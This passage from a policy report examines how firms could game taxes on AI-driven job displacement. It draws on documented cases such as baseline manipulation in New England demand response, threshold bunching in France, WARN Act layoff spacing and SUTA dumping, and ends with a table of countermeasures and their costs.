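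The other mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, turned its generator down by 3 megawatts shortly before measurement began each morning and back up just after it ended each evening. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), this cost about $10,000 and brought in $379,000. In their settlements, both mills admitted the facts without admitting or denying fraud.

The grid operator's market monitors referred the case to FERC. In February 2008 the operator raised the minimum offer from 50 to 121 dollars per megawatt-hour, so that it would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often. This was easy to do, but it shut out honest participants whenever the market price was below the new minimum. Penalties worked less well. FERC set Rumford's at 10 million dollars, but the company was bankrupt and paid only 200,000 dollars beyond the money it had to return. Lincoln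 was in liquidation when it accepted a penalty of 5 million dollars.

The AI counterpart would be to cut staff before the base year. Suppose a tax compares a firm's payroll each year with its payroll in a base year, and a firm with 1,000 staff plans to replace 200 of them with AI. Before the base year, it moves 100 of the 200 to an employment agency, which sends them back to do the same jobs. This lowers the firm's baseline to 900. When it adopts the AI, the firm ends the agency contract, dismisses the other 100, and pays tax on 100 jobs instead of 200. At 10,000 dollars per job per year, it saves a million dollars a year. If the agency charges an extra 15,000 dollars per worker for the base year, the move costs the firm 1.5 million dollars, which it recovers within two years.

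A firm could also dismiss the 100 people a year early, and they would actually lose a year's pay. A tax that legislators announce well in advance could therefore speed up some of the job losses it is meant to discourage.

A firm could game even a randomised hold-out group. If it pays tax on the labour its AI saves, it would want the teams without AI to look fast. If an outsider picks the teams at random, the firm can't choose its best people for the group without AI, but it could still offer that group bonuses to work faster.

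An auditor could detect the agency manoeuvre by looking for a rise in agency bills as payroll falls. A base period that ended before anybody proposed the tax would be a better protection, but it goes out of date. If firms' growth has a spread of 17 per cent a year and each year is independent of the last, a typical firm's workforce will be about 29 per cent away from its expected level after three years, regardless of any effect from AI.

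### Staying under a threshold

Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must set up a works council and share profits with staff. Far more firms report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) attribute this mainly to firms choosing to stay small rather than misreporting their size. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for larger firms and reduced welfare by 3.4 per cent of GDP, with workers the main losers.

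Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, and the spike in the number of firms at 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms that reported too few staff rose from about 50 per cent just below the threshold to about 70 per cent above it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the reported workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual workforce did.

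Under-reporting of headcount probably explains most of the spike, since the firms that did it grew about as fast as the others. It carried almost no risk, because there was no penalty for a wrong headcount on the tax return and labour inspectors were not interested in it, whereas a wrong payroll record could bring heavy fines. Using the payroll records to correct the problem would be cheap because the state already holds them.

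Finland offers evidence that firms change their real operations to stay below a tax threshold. From 1973 to 2009, firms that recorded more than 50,500 euros of depreciation a year on equipment and buildings paid an employer payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) estimates that this left 18 per cent fewer firms above the threshold and reduced employment at the affected firms by 10 per cent. A conventional comparison finds almost no effect, so the result depends on the paper's new method, which corrects for firms that stayed below the threshold because of the tax. If the estimates are right, this is a worrying precedent for taxes on automation, because a tax on firms with a lot of equipment reduced both their equipment and their jobs.

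American employers can also split a layoff to stay under a legal threshold. *Employers Should Carefully Consider WARN Act Windows* (2025), a guide by the law firm Parker Poe, explains that the federal notice law adds together all layoffs at a site within 30 days, and those within 90 days if they have similar causes. An employer that wants to cut 120 jobs could therefore dismiss 40 people at a time, 91 days apart, without reaching the 50 that trigger the law. The same firm's *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs* confirms that some employers stagger cuts for this reason. All 120 people would lose their right to 60 days' notice, although the later groups would keep their jobs longer.

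It is unclear how often firms structure layoffs to avoid having to give notice. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and WARN Act* (2024) describes a study that found the law had at most a small effect on how many workers received notice. The study listed such structuring as one possible reason but found no strong evidence for it.

New York's surcharge would give a large firm a strong reason to stop at 249 displaced workers. Under the federal rule about similar causes, an employer that bought claims software in March and payroll software in May could also argue that the two sets of layoffs had unrelated causes.

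Legislators can lower the threshold or lengthen the window over which job losses are counted. Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026) describes a federal bill that would require notice for layoffs of 10 people at a site. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) describes a state bill that would count AI displacement over any 12 months. Both would add paperwork, and firms could still stay just below the threshold. A tax that started with the first displaced job and rose evenly would remove the threshold, but the authority would then have to measure small numbers accurately, and baseline errors distort small numbers most.

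### Moving staff to escape a record

American states charge employers more for unemployment insurance if their former workers draw more benefits. Suppose a state taxes the first 10,000 dollars of each worker's pay at 8 per cent for firms with many past layoffs and 1 per cent for firms with few. An employer with 1,000 staff and many past layoffs pays 800,000 dollars a year. It can set up a shell company, employ a few people there until the shell earns the 1 per cent rate, and then transfer everyone else. The same people do the same work, but the bill falls to 100,000 dollars.

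Cramer (2003), in *Unemployment Insurance*, told Congress that 14 states had found such cases in the previous three years, with losses of more than 120 million dollars. An investigator posing as the owner of a building company phoned four consulting firms, and three offered to help. One called the method "kind of a shell game". At the time, 21 states had no law specifically addressing the practice.

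A 2004 federal law required every state to prohibit these schemes by January 2006 and set up procedures for finding them. Coffey, Vroman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of State Implementation of Section 303(K), SSA*, counted 208 full-time posts devoted to the task. By the end of September 2006, states had investigated 1,640 cases, found 787 violations and demanded 102 million dollars in extra tax. They had collected 52 million, or about 250,000 dollars per post, so enforcement probably paid for itself. These early figures do not show how many schemes went undetected, and 16 states had not yet investigated a case or assessed any extra tax.

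A firm facing a displacement tax could transfer its AI, rather than its staff, to another company. An insurer could put its AI system in a new subsidiary with no employees and move its claims contracts there. The subsidiary that previously handled the claims would then dismiss its claims handlers and report, truthfully, that it had lost its main customer. Authorities could detect this from ownership registers and treat companies under common control as one employer. Enforcing this rule would require investigators, as the insurance law did, and would sometimes catch ordinary reorganisations.

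### Relabelling causes and tasks

Employers have long saved money by calling employees independent contractors. A study commissioned by the Department of Labor in 2000 found that this denied unemployment benefits to 80,000 workers a year, according to the workers' rights group NELP (2015). Audits of fewer than 2 per cent of employers found 30,135 mislabelled workers in the last quarter of 2002. Such evasion can harm workers as well as the treasury, because their benefits depend on the label.

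An employer could attribute a layoff caused by AI to something else. No employer has ticked the automation box on New York's layoff notice form. According to the National Law Review, they give reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract or a relocation. When a layoff has several causes, an employer can omit AI and still give a true reason. An employer could also advertise jobs at wages that nobody would accept, to get the waiver that the New York State Senate bill offers to firms short of workers.

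Tasks are even easier to relabel. At the support desk in earlier sections, a tax on the salary people would have earned handling the AI's 200,000 tickets came to about 245,000 dollars. If the law exempted tickets that a person had handled, the company could pay staff to click "approve" on each of the AI's answers. At 10 seconds a ticket, this would take about 556 hours and cost about 13,300 dollars in wages.

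An auditor could use timestamps to detect staff clicking through reviews, but if a rule set a minimum review time, staff would just leave the window open. Counting paid hours instead of tasks would prevent this, but it would again require a baseline.

### Attrition and unfilled vacancies

An employer that doesn't want to report layoffs can simply not replace people who leave. The sources used here include no case of firms doing this to escape a tax, but firms that adopted AI programming tools have already cut hiring while departures stayed the same. A tax on layoffs would give them another reason to reduce staff this way.

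New York's surcharge would count only people whose employment the company ends or whose hours it substantially reduces. A firm with 5,000 staff, 15 per cent of whom quit or retire each year, could eliminate 250 jobs in four months by not replacing people who leave, and would owe nothing. Cutting jobs this way is lawful and does spare the firm's current staff, but it deprives job-seekers, many of them young, of the chance to be hired.

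Payroll records can reveal the pattern because they show how many departing workers in each occupation the firm replaces. Another New York bill would require larger firms to report each year on posts they had left unfilled because of AI. But a manager can abolish a post on paper before its holder leaves, and it is hard to tell whether a firm left a post unfilled because of AI or because it no longer needed the work. Taxing any fall in total staff would avoid this problem, but it would tax every firm that shrinks, whether or not AI was the cause.

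### Suppliers, foreign contractors and new firms

Staff leasing can let a firm keep its workers while passing their employment record to another company. A leasing company becomes the legal employer of people who work at the client's premises. If these workers later claim unemployment benefits, the leasing company's insurance rate may rise instead of the client's. Coffey and colleagues found that 36 states allowed leasing companies to report these workers as their own, while 17, up from nine in the mid-1990s, required them to report the payroll under the client's account.

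A firm could similarly buy a finished service from a contractor whose AI does the work, so that neither company reports any displacement. Making the customer responsible, as those 17 states did, would close the gap in principle, but a contractor may serve 50 customers with the same staff and software, and somebody would have to divide the lost hours among those customers. An auditor could at least look for firms whose payments to suppliers rise as their payroll falls.

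A foreign supplier is harder to monitor, because the tax authority has no access to its payroll or software. The authority could tax imported services, but the tax would also fall on work that foreigners did without AI. If a displacement tax led an employer to send work abroad, its domestic staff would lose their jobs and the official count would show no AI displacement.

A new company has no past payroll from which to measure job losses. Unemployment insurance has a similar gap, since states may charge firms without a record less than the standard rate of 5.4 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Unemployment Taxes and SUTA Dumping*. Most start-ups that use AI from the beginning would not be gaming the measure, but an established firm could close a department and buy the same service from a start-up owned by its former managers. Common-ownership rules would miss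 this if the two companies were independent.

The state could use an industry's average hours per unit of output as the baseline for new firms. Like any sector benchmark, however, this would make efficient new firms pay tax on jobs they had never cut, which would protect older firms from competition more reliably than it would protect their workers.

### Friendly advisers and assessors

An energy consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, proposed the scheme to Rumford's managers and received 5 per cent of the revenue. The managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultancy told them it was. FERC later imposed penalties of $7.5 million on the consultancy and $1.25 million on its head, Richard Silkman, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). The case was still in court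 in January 2019, more than eleven years after the mill set its baseline, as Akin Gump's *FERC Wins Statute of Limitations Fight in Market Manipulation Enforcement Case* records.

These cases involved advisers, not assessors. If firms could choose who assessed their AI displacement, as offset developers choose their auditors, they could lower their tax without a dishonest assessor. The support desk's records are consistent with anything from 33,300 to 100,000 displaced hours, depending on the assumptions about a year without AI. Without falsifying any numbers, a firm could hire an assessor who sincerely preferred the assumptions behind the lowest figure, and pay two-thirds less tax than it would under the highest.

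The tax authority could detect leniency by comparing different assessors' findings for similar clients. It could prevent most leniency by assigning assessors at random and paying them from a fee on all firms. Random assignment would stop firms from choosing among assessors, though it would not make assessors agree. The fee is the main cost, and the authority would also have to recruit enough qualified people who did no other work for the firms.

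### Running AI through untaxed channels

A tax on AI sales can be levied without measuring displacement, but firms can still avoid it. *Carbon Shelters*, a law review article, predicts that energy firms will design transactions that qualify for American clean-energy subsidies while using high-emission power. It attributes this to "safe harbours", arrangements that the rules treat as compliant without further proof. The prediction rests on a long record of tax shelters that meet the letter of the law.

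A company could avoid a token tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers, buying AI through a foreign affiliate, or asking its software supplier to include AI "free" in a subscription and raise the subscription price. The incentive to do so depends on the rate. A company that spends a million dollars a year on AI would pay 20,000 dollars at a rate of 2 per cent, which would barely cover the legal advice needed to avoid the tax. At the 61 per cent needed to cancel the payroll-tax advantage at the support desk, it would pay 610,000 dollars, enough to justify buying its own machines.

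*Carbon Shelters* argues for refusing subsidies to whole classes of risky transactions, even though some are harmless. The equivalent here would be to count part of any software price as AI spending unless the supplier could show otherwise. Invoices and equipment purchases would help auditors find other AI spending. Firms that bought ordinary software would bear part of the cost, and the rule would need an estimate of each product's AI content.

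### Which responses would harm workers

Workers lose most when a rule makes employers bring forward dismissals, stay small, stop hiring or send work abroad, while a firm that routes its AI through an affiliate mainly costs the treasury money. Strict penalties for false reports may push some firms from evasion into the changes that hurt workers more. In France, for example, better headcount checks could lead some firms that now under-report to actually limit themselves to 49 employees.

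| Behaviour | Documented in other schemes | Likely kind of response with AI | Who would lose | Countermeasure and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the baseline | Two mills spent 130,000 dollars and received 3.2 million | Avoidance, or a real change if cuts come early | Staff dismissed early | Earlier base period, which goes out of date |
| Staying under a threshold | False headcounts in France; 10 per cent fewer jobs at affected Finnish firms | Any of the three | Staff who lose notice or jobs | Tax from the first job, where errors are relatively largest |
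| Moving AI or staff between companies | 787 violations found by September 2006 | Avoidance or evasion | Treasury and other employers | Treat common owners as one firm; needs investigators |
| Relabelling causes or tasks | 30,135 mislabelled workers in one quarter | Mostly evasion | Treasury, and workers whose rights depend on the label | Count hours, which needs a baseline |
| Not replacing leavers | None found as a response to a tax | Real change | Job-seekers, especially the young | Count total staff, which also taxes firms that shrink for other reasons |
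| Buying from a supplier or abroad | Leased workers reported under the supplier | Avoidance, or a real change if work moves | Domestic staff | Make the customer report; hours are hard to divide |
| Using a new firm | Lower insurance rates for firms without a record | Avoidance or a real change | Staff at older firms | Industry baseline, which taxes efficient newcomers |
| Choosing a friendly assessor | Adviser paid 5 per cent of the mill's revenue | Avoidance or evasion | Treasury | Random assignment, paid for by a general fee |
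| Using untaxed AI channels | Predicted for clean-energy subsidies | Avoidance | Treasury | Broad rules, which also tax ordinary software |
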